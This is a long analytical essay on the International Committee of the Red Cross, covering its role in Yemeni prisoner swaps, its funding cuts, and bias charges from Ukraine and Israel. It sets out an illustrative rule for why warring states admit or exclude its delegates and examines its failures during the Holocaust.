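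The ICRC is sometimes more involved in negotiations than it suggests. Its page for families says that it takes no part in political negotiations and that its role begins only after the parties have reached an agreement. But the ICRC and the office of the UN envoy co-chaired the talks in Amman, Jordan, that produced the next deal. This is consistent with staying out of political negotiations if talks about prisoners count as humanitarian. But a co-chair is present while the parties negotiate over names, so the claim that the ICRC's role begins only after an agreement is too simple.

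That deal, signed on 14 May 2026, was to be the largest of the war. The Houthis' chief negotiator on prisoners said it would free 1,100 people linked to his side in return for 580 others, including seven Saudis and 20 Sudanese, according to ABC News' *Yemen sides agree to release over 1,600 detainees in the largest swap*. The two sides set the exchange for 11 July and then called it off, each blaming the other. According to a military source on the government's side, cited in Xinhua's *Yemen rivals reaffirm prisoner swap commitment after postponement* (2026), another cause was a protest by armed tribesmen in Aden against freeing Houthi detainees accused of assassinating senior commanders.

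The ICRC could keep its planes ready and stay in touch with both sides, but it couldn't press either of them to go ahead or calm the protesters in Aden. The same month, the truce that had largely held since 2022 collapsed, and by mid-November the new fighting had killed more than 1,600 people, according to UN figures in The New Arab's *Yemen's Houthis free 600 pro-government fighters, ICRC says*.

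Releases continued in October, when the Houthis freed 159 detainees in Sanaa without a deal. On 15 November they freed 600 government fighters captured since July. Before each release, ICRC delegates interviewed the detainees and medical staff examined them. Europa Press' *Los hutíes liberan a 600 detenidos en relación con el conflicto armado* reports that the November interviews were private, and that the ICRC stressed it had not chosen who or how many would be freed.

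The ICRC has reason to stress this. The Houthis' negotiator called the November release the largest unilateral one in the history of the conflict and complained that his opponents had done nothing similar. The ICRC's presence makes such claims more believable, whichever side is releasing captives. A more general worry is that trading captives gives armed groups a reason to take more. The ICRC leaves the selection to the parties, which spares it from judging who deserves to go home but also gives it no say over whether the sick or the longest-held go first. The 2,029 people on the planes presumably thought the arrangement worthwhile.

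### Who pays

The ICRC is funded by voluntary contributions. Governments have supplied about 82 per cent of them on average over five years, according to the ICRC's *Our finances*. In 2025 donors gave about 1.76 billion Swiss francs, 84 per cent of it from governments and the European Commission (ICRC, 2026).

The United States is the largest donor. The ICRC (2025) lists 26 members of its Donor Support Group, which is open to those who give at least 10 million francs a year. Three are institutions: the European Commission, the World Bank and the African Development Bank. The other 23 are governments, most of them Western or allied to the West. Neither Russia nor China is a member.

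The evidence that the ICRC works for the West is fairly weak, though a suspicious government could conclude that it does. The United States was already the ICRC's largest donor when ICRC delegates reported abuse in American prisons in Iraq. In 2005 a policy committee of Republican senators accused the ICRC of working against American interests and questioned the funding, but the funding continued. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates both fought the Houthis and belong to the ICRC's donor group, yet the Houthis still let the ICRC fly prisoners out of Sanaa.

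Donors can still shape the ICRC's work without buying its opinions. Only 45 per cent of the 2025 contributions were flexible, so that the ICRC could spend them where it saw the greatest need. Donors had tied the rest, usually to a country or a programme. The ICRC promises to help people according to need, but it can't fully keep that promise if its donors care about some wars more than others. In its *Renewed Appeal 2026* (2026), it asks for flexible money especially for conflicts that "have fallen out of the spotlight".

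The more immediate problem is that the ICRC's funding is shrinking. In the spring of 2023 it expected to fall about 430 million francs short and announced some 1,500 job cuts. In November 2025 its Assembly approved a budget of 1.8 billion francs for 2026, 17 per cent less than the year before. The ICRC said it would cut about 2,900 positions, or roughly one in six, with a third of the cuts coming through voluntary departures and unfilled vacancies. In Devex's *The Red Cross is losing thousands of jobs*, its spokesman blamed reduced funding from countries including the United States, Britain and Germany. About 200 of the people affected worked at headquarters in Geneva, according to Bluewin's *ICRC has to give up 2900 full-time positions worldwide* (2025).

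The percentages imply a 2025 budget of nearly 2.2 billion francs, about 400 million more than donors gave that year. The 2026 budget is close to what donors gave in 2025, so the ICRC seems to have stopped budgeting for donations it only hoped to receive.

The funding cuts don't look like punishment. The same governments were cutting aid of all kinds and spending more on defence, and a Reuters report in the Gulf Daily News links the American reduction to President Trump's overhaul of foreign assistance. But cuts can reduce prison visits even if donors intend no harm. In 2025 the ICRC made 1,437 visits to 557 places of detention, compared with 2,435 places visited in 2004. Governments may have closed some prisons to the ICRC, and it may have chosen to visit fewer places more often, so the decline can't all be attributed to the cuts, but they will make it harder to reverse.

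The ICRC says it will look for new donors. More money from governments outside the West would make it less dependent on a few allied states and might also make it look more neutral. New donors would not help much with the tied contributions, because they too would prefer to fund particular conflicts.

### Charges of bias

Ukraine and Israel have both accused the ICRC of being soft on their enemies, and in each case the anger began over prisoners its delegates could not reach.

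Ukrainians were already suspicious of the ICRC in March 2022, when Maurer went to Moscow and shook hands with Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister. The ICRC was also considering an office in Rostov-on-Don, a Russian city near the border to which Russia was moving people from occupied parts of Ukraine. The chairman of a Ukrainian parliamentary committee asked it to drop the plan because the office might lend legitimacy to deportations. The ICRC answered that it had to speak to both governments to help people on both sides, and that it had never taken part in a forced evacuation.

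That October President Volodymyr Zelensky accused the ICRC of neglecting its duty to the prisoners at Olenivka. The ICRC replied that blaming it for Russia's refusals did not help prisoners or their families. That was true, but it did not answer Zelensky's complaint that the ICRC was not trying hard enough. Outsiders had no good way to check that complaint because the ICRC keeps most of its requests private.

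Most of the prisoners whom delegates have seen were in Ukraine, which obeys the rule, while the country that breaks it gets very little inspection. In his interview with RFE/RL, Krähenbühl responded to this imbalance by publicly thanking the Ukrainian authorities for their cooperation, which is about as close as he could come to criticising the other side without naming a violation.

He was also asked about the Ukrainian children whom Russia has taken from occupied territory. He said the ICRC had helped return about 100 of them since 2022, some after Qatar approached it. Ukraine counts more than 19,000 such children. The ICRC can act only on requests and with Russia's agreement, but the number returned understandably did not impress people in Kyiv.

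Some of the anger at the ICRC is over the actions of National Societies, which it does not control. In 2023 the head of the Belarusian Red Cross said that his organisation had helped to bring Ukrainian children to Belarus, and the federation of National Societies suspended it. National Societies share the ICRC's emblem, so the public understandably confuses the two.

Israel's charges concern the hostages whom Hamas and other groups took to Gaza on 7 October 2023. ICRC delegates could not visit them. That November the Israeli foreign minister, Eli Cohen, said the Red Cross had no right to exist if it could not get to them. In December the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, urged the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, to put public pressure on Hamas. She told him it would not work, because the more the ICRC pressed Hamas in public, the more Hamas would shut the door.

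An obvious reply to her answer is that the ICRC already had no access to the hostages. But it still had to protect its part in any release. Its vehicles collected most of the roughly 100 hostages whom Hamas freed during a truce that November, and critics began calling it a taxi service. In early 2025 Hamas turned the handovers into ceremonies, with armed men, crowds and a stage, and at some of them an ICRC representative signed papers in front of the cameras. Many Israelis thought the ICRC was taking part in propaganda. The ICRC said it had asked for private and dignified handovers, and that its staff could not confront armed men without endangering the hostages.

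Whether the ICRC treats similar cases alike is better evidence of its fairness than whether it angers both sides, though its defenders sometimes talk as if angering both were enough. Zelensky and Netanyahu wanted much the same thing, open pressure on a captor that was keeping delegates out, and the ICRC gave both the same answer. On that comparison, the charge of bias is weak. The stronger complaint, which both men could make, is that the ICRC is equally gentle with every captor, including those who have stopped giving it anything in return.

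## Why warring states admit the ICRC or shut it out

The ICRC can't force its way into a camp, so its access depends mainly on what the detaining power expects to gain or lose by letting it in. Governments seldom explain these decisions candidly, and outsiders usually have to infer their reasons.

### A rule for illustration

Suppose a government lets visitors into its camps when

P + G > C

P is the protection a government gains for its own people in enemy hands by admitting the ICRC. G is the legal and reputational gain, such as the goodwill of allies who care about the Geneva Conventions. C is the harm to the government from what the visitors would see, which might be starving men or the whereabouts of a captive it wants to hide. The rule is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities and few cabinets would set out their reasons this way.

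P depends on how many of the government's people the enemy holds, how much the government cares about them, and how much its own decision changes what the enemy does. If the enemy will admit the ICRC regardless, the government's captured soldiers get their visits anyway, so P is zero even if the enemy holds a hundred thousand of them. P is also zero if the enemy will refuse regardless. In both cases G alone has to outweigh C.

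Under article 126, a government must admit delegates whatever its enemy does, and article 13 of the same treaty forbids reprisals against prisoners. A government that obeys both articles can't threaten to mistreat its prisoners or close its camps to delegates, so it gives up its most direct way of making an enemy care about P. States accepted these rules anyway, partly because prisoners had suffered from reprisals in the First World War.

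### Reprisals in the First World War

In early 1915 Winston Churchill, who was running the British navy, separated captured German submariners from other prisoners because their boats had been sinking merchant ships. Germany responded by putting 39 British officers in prison cells, choosing several from prominent families. Britain ended the special treatment that June, after Churchill had left that post, and Germany sent the officers back to ordinary camps.

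France kept some of its German prisoners in Africa, and Germany said the climate and work there were ruining their health. In 1916 Germany sent thousands of French prisoners to hard labour in occupied parts of the Russian Empire, and France later moved the German prisoners back to Europe.

In 1917 Germany objected that the British and French were making German prisoners work within range of German guns. In response, it made newly captured British soldiers work under British shellfire on short rations, and encouraged them to write home to anyone influential. That spring the governments agreed to keep prisoners at least 30 kilometres behind the lines, but the German army was using prisoners near the front again in 1918.

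P was large in all these disputes because each side held many of the other's men, families made sure their governments cared about the prisoners, and each side changed its conduct in response to the other. The letters home were meant to make British ministers care more.

Reprisals sometimes got results, but they did so by hurting prisoners who had no say in the policy, and a government that believed a false rumour could start a round of them. A neutral visitor's report could help by giving the other side more reliable information than rumour. In July 1916 the ICRC publicly appealed to the belligerents to stop taking reprisals against prisoners, and the 1929 Convention banned them.

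### Western and Soviet prisoners in German hands

The Tokyo war crimes tribunal counted about 235,000 British and American prisoners held by Germany and Italy during the Second World War, of whom about 9,300, or 4 per cent, died. The historian Christian Streit estimated that Germany captured 5.7 million Soviet soldiers and that 3.3 million of them, about 58 per cent, died. Other historians give lower totals for the Soviet dead, but these don't change the comparison much.

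The rule fits the treatment of Western prisoners well. Britain and the United States held German soldiers, and each side watched how the other treated its men. In October 1942 Germany tied the hands of more than a thousand prisoners, many of them Canadians captured at Dieppe, after finding that British raiders had bound German captives. Britain and Canada shackled German prisoners in return. Britain stopped that December, but Germany continued for almost another year, though less and less strictly. The 1929 ban on reprisals did not prevent the shackling, but neither side escalated further.

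In February 1945, after the bombing of Dresden, Hitler proposed renouncing the Geneva Convention. The staff of General Alfred Jodl, the armed forces' chief of operations, wrote out the advantages and disadvantages, a calculation few governments have left on paper, and Jodl advised against renouncing the convention. By then the Western Allies held far more German prisoners than Germany held British and American ones.

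Germany's treatment of Soviet prisoners fits much less well. In July 1941 the Soviet government offered, through Sweden, to observe the Hague rules on prisoners if Germany did the same. Germany declined, although accepting could have secured some protection for its own men. It held far more prisoners than the Soviets did and expected to win within months, so P may have looked small.

A low P still doesn't explain millions of deaths. The rule assumes that a government has already settled how it treats its prisoners and must decide whether to let anyone look. Germany's leaders had adopted a policy of letting Soviet prisoners starve. When Admiral Wilhelm Canaris, the head of German military intelligence, objected to their treatment on legal and practical grounds in September 1941, Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel replied that such scruples belonged to chivalrous warfare and that this war was meant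 to destroy a world view. It's hard to see what reciprocal offer would have changed the leaders' minds. About two million Soviet prisoners had died by February 1942. Conditions later improved somewhat, mainly because Germany needed labour.

Stalin also cared little about his captured soldiers. An order of August 1941 treated surrender as close to treason and threatened the families of men who gave themselves up. He never let ICRC delegates visit his German prisoners. About 360,000 of them died according to Soviet records, and more than a million according to West German estimates.

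Japan taught its soldiers never to surrender and likewise showed little interest in those who did, so the Western Allies gained little leverage by treating Japanese prisoners well. The Tokyo tribunal found that 27 per cent of the British and American prisoners in Japanese hands had died.

### Korea

When the Korean War began in June 1950, none of the main belligerents had ratified the new Geneva Conventions, though both sides announced they would respect the rules on prisoners. The American-led United Nations Command let ICRC delegates into its camps in the south, where they criticised much of what they saw. Neither North Korea nor China, whose troops joined the war that autumn, ever let them in. North Korea sent the ICRC two lists naming 110 prisoners in total, then sent no more.

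In the Korean War, the northern side had many captured soldiers to protect. When negotiators exchanged lists in December 1951, the UN Command named about 132,000 prisoners it held, and the northern side named about 11,500. But the ICRC was visiting prisoners in the south regardless of whether the north admitted it, so P was zero. G was small too, because North Korea's allies weren't pressing it to open its camps. The northern side also had much to lose from exposure, since some 2,700 of the roughly 7,100 Americans captured during the war died, most of them in the first year.

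So far the rule explains the refusal, but the northern camps stayed shut even though conditions in them improved markedly during 1951. If fear of exposure had been the main reason, the northern governments should have become more willing to admit visitors as they had less to hide. Distrust probably mattered as well. They regarded the ICRC as a tool of the West, and in 1952 they would not accept its offer to investigate their claim that the Americans were using germ warfare.

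The armistice of July 1953 finally let in delegates of a different kind, joint teams from the National Societies of both sides, which visited camps during the final exchanges. Each side's visitors got in because the other's did, so P rose above zero for a few weeks. The northern governments also had their own people on the teams, which must have made the visits easier to accept.

### Gaza

ICRC delegates never saw any of the more than 250 hostages taken in the October 2023 attack. The ICRC says it asked for access from the first day and kept asking for information about their health. One of its officials told Fox News in *Red Cross official says org has been prepared* that it would "jump at" any chance to reach them.

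For Hamas, C was very high. A delegate who met a hostage would learn where the hostage was held while Israeli troops were searching for him, and even a perfectly discreet delegate might have been followed. Hamas valued the hostages as something to trade, and it could trade them without letting anyone inspect them first. After the ceasefire of October 2025, the ICRC carried 20 living hostages to the Israeli authorities and 1,809 Palestinian detainees to Gaza and the West Bank, according to the British Red Cross's *What is the Red Cross doing to help hostages taken from Israel*.

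For decades, Israel let the ICRC visit Palestinian prisoners regularly and gave it lists of their names. It stopped both after Hamas's October 2023 attack. *The Red Cross Visitations of Hostages and Prisoners*, an explainer from the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, says the head of the prison service published a confidential letter in which the ICRC had reminded Israel of its duties. Libnanews' *Palestinian prisoners* reports that the government defended the suspension by pointing to Hamas's refusal to let the ICRC see the hostages. The government told the courts that security required the suspension until all the hostages had returned.

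Israel used reciprocity as a threat, and it doesn't seem to have worked, since Hamas did not admit delegates. Hamas may have cared more about getting detainees released than about getting them visits, and Israel's offer could hardly outweigh the risk of revealing where the hostages were.

Reciprocity was probably not Israel's only reason, because visits did not resume once the hostages were home. In October 2025, the month the last living hostages came back, the defence minister, Israel Katz, ordered a ban on security grounds. The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic intelligence service, had warned that Red Cross staff could pass information to prisoners, according to JNS's *Red Cross visits to imprisoned terrorists slated to resume*. The ban was still in place after the last hostage's body came back to Israel in 2026.

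The national security minister, Itamar Ben-Gvir, gave another reason, calling the return of visits a blow to deterrence and partly crediting harsher prison conditions for a 75 per cent fall in attacks. The Shin Bet recorded a fall in serious attacks in the West Bank and Jerusalem, from 231 in 2024 to 54 in 2025, but the figures don't show that prison conditions caused it. His argument also implies that if visits led to softer conditions, he would count that as a reason against allowing visits.

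A state that admits delegates also risks their finding evidence of ill-treatment. Palestinian prisoners' organisations count 92 deaths in Israeli custody since the war began, according to Arab News' *Israel returns body of Palestinian child who died in custody last year* (2026). One was Walid Khaled Ahmad, aged 17, who died in Megiddo prison in March 2025. The organisations say that guards starved him and denied him medical care. An Israeli court closed the investigation, saying that it had exhausted all lines of inquiry, and the prison service has denied systematic ill-treatment. Independent visits would have helped to establish who was right. AlTaher (2026), in *Israel's top court lifts ban on Red Cross visits to jailed Palestinians*, notes that Israel's ban on visits kept detainees from reporting ill-treatment.

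Pressure from inside Israel shifted the policy. ACRI and three other Israeli rights groups had petitioned the Supreme Court in February 2024, and on 3 June 2026 it ruled for them. According to ACRI's account in The Straits Times' *Israeli Supreme Court strikes down ban on Red Cross prison visits*, the court found that the ban lacked an adequate basis in Israeli law or in Israel's international obligations. Ben-Gvir's party then proposed a law to keep the ICRC out. The bill failed on 30 June because the government's ultra-Orthodox partners withheld their votes in an unrelated quarrel over military service.

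Israel's government has been slow to obey the Supreme Court's ruling. On 9 September delegates visited an Israeli military detention site, where they met officials and saw some of the facilities but had no contact with detainees. By the end of that month the government was in breach of the ruling, and the court gave it until 11 October to explain how it would let visits resume, according to Swan (2026), *Give Red Cross access to Palestinian prisoners, Israel's Supreme Court demands*.

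Israel then gave the ICRC a list of detainees from Gaza. Yohanan's *For first time since Oct. 7, Red Cross confirms it received list* reported on 25 October that this was the first complete information Israel had provided since the war began. A Palestinian association for missing persons disputes that the list is complete and also wants the places of detention, including military ones. Some families learned from the list that their relatives were alive. On 2 November other families gathered at the ICRC's office in Gaza to ask for news, and Spoljaric said that talks on visits were continuing daily.

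Palestinian groups counted about 9,300 detainees in early October, including 3,101 whom Israel was holding without charge or trial. The government sent names before it allowed interviews, as one would expect if C is much lower for a list than for a visit.

### Russia and Ukraine

Ukraine estimated in February 2026 that Russia held about 7,000 Ukrainians and Ukraine held nearly 4,000 Russians. The estimate comes from one side, but it is good enough for a worked example.

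If each government values protection for one of its own captured soldiers at one unit, and we leave G aside for now, strictly mutual visits would gain Russia 4,000 units and expose its treatment of 7,000 prisoners. Russia would agree only if exposing its treatment of one prisoner harmed it by less than 4,000/7,000, or about 0.57 units. Ukraine would gain 7,000 units and expose its treatment of 4,000 prisoners, so it could accept up to 1.75 units of harm per prisoner, about three times as much as Russia.

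There is no such bargain, because Ukraine admits the ICRC whatever Russia does. Russia's P is therefore zero, and G alone has to outweigh the harm to Russia from exposing its treatment of 7,000 people. That harm is probably large, given the UN evidence of systematic torture.

Ukraine's P is also close to zero, since admitting ICRC delegates hasn't led Russia to open its prisons to them. Ukraine must have other reasons for letting them in. It depends on Western governments that expect it to follow the law. It also runs a hotline for Russian soldiers who want to surrender, and they are more likely to call if they expect decent treatment. The ICRC's visits probably reveal little that Ukraine wants to hide.

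Russia meanwhile benefits from the ICRC's work in Ukraine without opening its own prisons to it. *Russia, ICRC cooperate on fate of military personnel, civilians*, a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, quotes the human rights commissioner, Yana Lantratova, thanking the ICRC in July 2026 for finding and visiting captured Russians, putting them in touch with their families and helping to return the dead. Her office said that more than 1,000 of the roughly 1,700 prisoners the ICRC had helped to identify were already home, according to the Russian news site Mail.ru. It also said that prisoners from both countries had received more than 5,000 parcels through this cooperation.

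Lantratova made these remarks when Spoljaric visited Moscow on 1 and 2 July. Access to prisoners of war was one of the main subjects of the trip, according to the ICRC's *Russia* (2026). The announcement quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *ICRC president arrives in Russia to discuss urgent humanitarian issues* used the milder phrase "ensuring the rights of prisoners of war".

Lantratova's office gave a much more favorable account of the meeting. According to the state news agency RIA Novosti, it said the two sides had agreed to continue "mutual visits" to prisoners, and that inspections had found conditions in line with most international standards. The agency did not report who had carried out the inspections. That week Swissinfo's *International Red Cross president visits Moscow* also reported that the ICRC had visited Ukrainians in Russia several times, but gave no dates. Readers could have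 concluded that ICRC delegates still had access to prisoners.

The ICRC corrected that impression in September, when it confirmed a BBC report that Russia had not let it in since 2024. It told Reuters first and AFP five days later, adding to AFP that the families waiting for news "are impatient, as are we." The confirmation came at least 20 months after the last visit. In February its director-general had said only that access fell short of what the ICRC wanted.

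Delegates had visited 8,400 prisoners by February and more than 9,800 by the end of August. The additional 1,400 or so must all have been in Ukraine, so the gap in visits between the two countries was still widening while Spoljaric was in Moscow.

Russia did allow some visits to Ukrainian prisoners in October. It admitted Cardinal Zuppi, the Pope's envoy, and had begun sending Lantratova's staff, according to UNN's *Russia allowed a foreign envoy to visit Ukrainian prisoners*. Her staff work for the captor, so their visits can't replace independent ones. On 23 October Russia released 270 Ukrainian soldiers and civilians. UA.News' *For the first time since the start of the war* cites Lubinets, Lantratova's Ukrainian counterpart, as saying that they came home severely exhausted and described some improvement in conditions but also systematic torture.

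Lubinets used Cardinal Zuppi's visit to criticise the ICRC. On 28 October he said that its president, Spoljaric, had not acted on his repeated proposals with enough persistence, and he cited the cardinal as proof that pressure works, according to UA.News' *Lubinec criticized the Red Cross for not putting enough pressure on Russia*. The visit is weaker evidence than he suggests, because the Vatican also works largely through quiet diplomacy. The more obvious difference is that Russia had more to gain and less to lose by admitting Zuppi. Admitting a cardinal earns goodwill with the Pope, and one visit by a churchman reveals much less than repeated private interviews by delegates who record names.

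Ukraine is also negotiating over a monitoring group from third countries and has given Russia a list of possible members. This seems a sensible way to raise G, provided the list includes countries whose good opinion Russia wants.

Some Ukrainians might prefer to shut the ICRC out until Russia lets it in. That would break article 126 of the Third Geneva Convention, lose Ukraine goodwill abroad, and probably fail. Russia recovers its soldiers through exchanges, so it needs ICRC visits to them less. Israel also tried withholding access, but that did not get delegates in to see the captives in Gaza, although Hamas had a reason to hide them that Russia doesn't share.

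### Where the rule fails

The rule can't explain why Russia admitted delegates in 2022 and stopped after 2024. Ukraine was letting the ICRC in throughout, so P did not change. Perhaps Russia had more to hide later, or cared less about its reputation once it had little left to lose in the West. Outsiders have no independent measure of G or C, so they can't tell which explanation is right. Because the rule can be made to fit any outcome afterwards, it helps organise a government's reasons but is poor at predicting what the government will do next.

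Officials in the same government can disagree about whether to admit the ICRC. In Israel, the defence minister, the prison service, the judges and the coalition parties wanted different things, and the issue of military service decided the vote that determined the fate of the bill on ICRC visits. Russia's human rights commissioner may sincerely want visits that the prison authorities refuse. The ICRC's best chance may be to find an official who already agrees with it, as in the American prisons in Iraq.

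The rule also leaves out the practical help the ICRC brings. Most places where delegates visited detainees in the early 2000s were not at war, so no enemy held the government's soldiers and P was zero. Many of those governments probably wanted medicine, a repaired water system or an outside view of their prisons.

*When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), a statistical study of twentieth-century wars by the political scientist James Morrow, suggests that reciprocity matters. Enemies tended to match each other's conduct, and did so more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty. That makes the Korean case, where neither side had ratified, a little less surprising. It doesn't help much to explain the case of Russia and Ukraine, which are both bound by the Third Convention.

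The ICRC lowers C by working confidentially, and it raises G when it persuades other governments to press for access. It has almost no influence over P, which depends on the prisoner having a government that holds enemy captives and wants him back. Some captives had no such government, including most of the Jews in German-occupied Europe.

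## The ICRC and the Holocaust

Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered about six million Jews during the Second World War. The ICRC learned of the killing while it was going on. It sent food to some concentration camps, and a few of its delegates protected thousands of people. But it never publicly condemned the genocide, and until 1944 its leaders hardly protested in private either. The ICRC now regards this as the greatest failure in its history.

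### The German Red Cross

The ICRC relied on National Societies for much of its information, including the German Red Cross, which the Nazis controlled. In June 1933, a few months after Hitler took office, the German Red Cross agreed with the interior ministry that all its officials and nurses would be "Aryans". In *Remembering the Shoah*, the ICRC and World Jewish Congress's record of a 2015 meeting in Geneva, the historian Deborah Lipstadt says the agreement broke Red Cross principles and asks what would have happened if the ICRC had threatened to cut its ties with the German Red Cross. Nobody can know, but a protest would have put less at risk in 1933 than during the war, when the ICRC had prisoners in Germany to protect.

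By the 1940s Ernst Grawitz, the chief medical officer of the SS, was in charge of the German Red Cross, although a duke was its nominal president. The SS also ran the concentration camps. When the ICRC asked the German Red Cross about a deported Jew, its inquiry went to an organization led by a colleague of the people who had deported him.

Carl Burckhardt, a historian and member of the Committee, visited Dachau and two other camps in 1935, and another ICRC representative visited Dachau in 1938. The ICRC then asked to see all the camps, and Germany refused. Germany made a rare exception in 1940, when it let two delegates see a group of Dutch hostages at Buchenwald.

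In December 1939 the ICRC's president, Max Huber, asked the German Red Cross to arrange a visit to Jews whom the Nazis had deported from Vienna to Poland. The German authorities refused to discuss these deportees. According to the ICRC's account, it then stopped raising the question of Jews directly. It asked only about people whom Germany had arrested or deported, without mentioning their religion or origins, though most were clearly Jews.

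On 29 April 1942 the German Red Cross told the ICRC that it would give no information on "non-Aryan" detainees and asked it to stop enquiring about them. Fletcher dates a similar announcement, about Jews held by the German police, to August 1941. These may have been two separate messages, but the ICRC had the refusal in writing by the spring of 1942 at the latest.

The ICRC also doubted that it had any right to ask. No treaty protected most civilians, and the ICRC regarded Germany's treatment of German Jews as a domestic matter. Jean-Etienne Schwarzenberg, who ran its relief work for camp inmates, wrote that the organization could not ignore sovereign states' racially discriminatory laws. He feared that if it intervened for Jews, governments would think it was judging those laws and so taking a political position.

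This was a narrow reading of neutrality, and it was hard to reconcile with impartiality. It also conflicted with Huber's statement to German journalists in 1940 that the ICRC was not confined to the law in force and could act wherever people were in distress. He added, "This lack of rights is perhaps the secret of our organisation's strength."

### What Geneva knew by the summer of 1942

From 1940 and 1941, National Societies in other countries sent reports to Geneva of deportations and of mass shootings by the SS in the east. At first these seemed to be rumours, but eyewitnesses soon confirmed many of them. In August 1942 Gerhart Riegner, the World Jewish Congress representative in Geneva, apparently told Burckhardt, who had taught him in the 1930s, of a plan to exterminate Europe's Jews. Burckhardt also seems to have heard about the killing from friends in the German Foreign Ministry.

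In *Dialogue with the past*, a 2002 address, François Bugnion, then the ICRC's director for international law, said there is no doubt that senior ICRC officials knew of the genocide by the summer of 1942. Others at the ICRC have given a later date. Jean Pictet, who was Huber's secretary in 1942, told the film-maker Claude Lanzmann that he had known that year of terrible camps but had not believed in a planned extermination until 1943 (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, *Transcript of the Shoah Interview with Jean Pictet*). He admitted that his memory for dates was poor.

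Burckhardt may have known more than his colleagues. The archives can't settle this, because they contain no record of the private conversations in which the ICRC's leaders shared such news.

The news was also hard to believe. Riegner warned in his first cable to London and New York that he could not confirm it. Pictet said that long experience had taught the ICRC to "deduct a zero" from reports of atrocities, and that it protested only about facts its own delegates had observed. But Germany could prevent the ICRC from getting such first-hand proof by keeping delegates out of the camps. The ICRC was less strict in 1983, when its appeal about prisoners in Iran relied partly on other sources.

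### The appeal that the ICRC dropped

During the summer of 1942 the ICRC considered a public appeal about the conduct of the war. It would have covered four matters:

- the growing number of air raids on towns and cities;
- the tightening of the blockade;
- the deportation, taking hostage and massacre of civilians;
- the treatment of prisoners of war whom the 1929 Convention did not protect.

Pictet wrote the draft that September. He recalled that his first version was much more striking than the fourth, which went to the full Committee. The fourth version referred to people of various nationalities whom governments had deported or held hostage, and who might lose their lives for acts they had not committed. It did not mention Jews. The deportations were only one of its four items, and two others, on bombing and blockade, would have applied to the Allies at least as much as to Germany.

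The ICRC was also trying a private approach. On 24 September its chief delegate in Berlin, Roland Marti, took a note to the German Foreign Ministry. According to Farré, the note proposed treating foreign detainees like interned enemy civilians, who could receive letters and food parcels, if the Allies did the same. Fletcher says it also asked for visits. The request left out German Jews, whom no foreign state could claim as its own, but it still failed.

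Before the Committee met to decide on the appeal, its members gave their opinions in writing. Most of the 23 favoured some kind of public statement but disagreed about its form. One supporter was Marguerite Frick-Cramer, who had organised the card index of 1914 as Marguerite Cramer. Pictet was also in favour, but he was taking the minutes and had no vote.

Burckhardt opposed the appeal, as did two men with close ties to the Swiss government. Philipp Etter belonged to both the Committee and the Federal Council and was Switzerland's president that year. Edouard de Haller was a diplomat trusted by the foreign ministry. According to *Der 4. August 1942*, an article on refugee policy by the Swiss historian Zaugg, they were among the leading members who blocked the appeal.

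The Federal Council did not want to provoke Germany, which together with its allies and conquests surrounded most of Switzerland. It also had its own reasons to avoid the subject of deportation, since an ICRC appeal would have invited people to ask why Switzerland was sending deportees' relatives and neighbours back. On 4 August, while Etter was on holiday, three ministers had decided to turn back more refugees, even if this put the refugees' lives in danger, and Switzerland closed its border nine days later.

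The Committee met on 14 October 1942 to decide whether to issue the appeal, a few days after Germany had begun shackling British and Canadian prisoners. Members feared that Germany might renounce the Geneva Convention altogether. Pictet said the ICRC had also received a veiled threat that Germany would expel its delegates if it pressed too hard about civilian detainees. Expulsion would have ended the ICRC's visits to prisoner-of-war camps, and probably the food parcels too. Even the members who most wanted the appeal conceded that it would not stop Germany, and the Committee decided not to issue it.

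Bugnion says the minutes give an impression of helplessness. He thinks Etter's intervention "certainly helped to tip the scales". It is hard to say whether it was decisive, since a committee that expected its appeal to achieve nothing might have dropped it anyway. It is clearer that a member of a government with a direct interest in the outcome should not have taken part.

On 7 November, Burckhardt confirmed to Paul Squire, the American consul in Geneva, that Hitler had ordered his officials to make the Reich "free of Jews". He added that since there was nowhere to send them, this could mean only one thing. The US government was checking Riegner's reports at the time, so confirmation from a man with good contacts in Berlin was valuable. The State Department was convinced by the end of that month, and in December the Allies declared publicly that Germany was exterminating the Jews. Burckhardt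 had privately told one belligerent far more than the ICRC's abandoned appeal would have told the public.

### Parcels to the concentration camps

In January 1943 Germany allowed the ICRC to send parcels to foreign inmates of concentration camps if the ICRC knew their names and locations. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had decided in October 1942 that some inmates could receive food from their families. Farré thinks the camp authorities found parcels useful for rewarding some groups of inmates over others. For the ICRC, the scheme was a compromise between members who wanted to help deportees and those who feared for its work with prisoners of war.

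The Agency's usual method did not work because Germany would not send lists. The ICRC had to make its own from family letters, escapees' accounts and notes that deportees had thrown from trains. It began with about 50 names, sent each person a parcel and got signed receipts back. One receipt from Dachau had the names of about ten other inmates on the back, so the ICRC could send them parcels too. By 1 March 1945 the ICRC had details of about 56,000 deportees, and by the end of the war 105,000.

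The ICRC's scheme for sending food to concentration camps had very little food in its first year. The Allied blockade authorities let food through to prisoners of war because ICRC delegates could check that the prisoners got it. They would not do the same for concentration camps, which delegates could not inspect, so the ICRC had to buy most of the scheme's food within Europe.

This began to change in January 1944, when President Roosevelt set up the War Refugee Board to rescue Jews and other people the Nazis were persecuting. The ICRC soon received $100,000 from the American Jewish Joint Distribution Committee, a relief charity. It spent the money on parcels for Theresienstadt, vitamin-enriched milk for Krakow and aid for Jews deported to Romanian-held territory, among other things. That summer it also got food from the *Cristina*, a sunken cargo ship that had been carrying parcels for prisoners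 of war. Because of doubts about whether the food was still good, the ICRC used it to make 25,600 parcels for the concentration camps instead of sending it to the prisoners of war.

The number of parcels the ICRC sent to the concentration camps is uncertain. The ICRC's website gives 122,000. Pictet gave 1.6 million, a figure that also appears in the ICRC's post-war report and includes parcels distributed after the German surrender. Farré thinks 751,000, the lowest figure he found in ICRC documents, is closest to the truth. Prisoners of war from the Western Allies received more than 24 million parcels through the ICRC, about 32 times Farré's figure. The camps held around 700,000 people in early 1945, so his figure amounts to roughly one parcel per inmate over the whole war.

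Guards and privileged inmates stole many of these parcels. Former inmates of Mauthausen said that guards had eaten the food and made them sign the receipts, so a signature did not always prove that the inmate had received the food. In March 1945 seven railway wagons with more than 20,000 parcels apparently disappeared at Buchenwald. Pictet thought that thefts were few. Lipstadt, at the other extreme, says there is no evidence that inmates received the parcels, but the names from Dachau show that at least some did.

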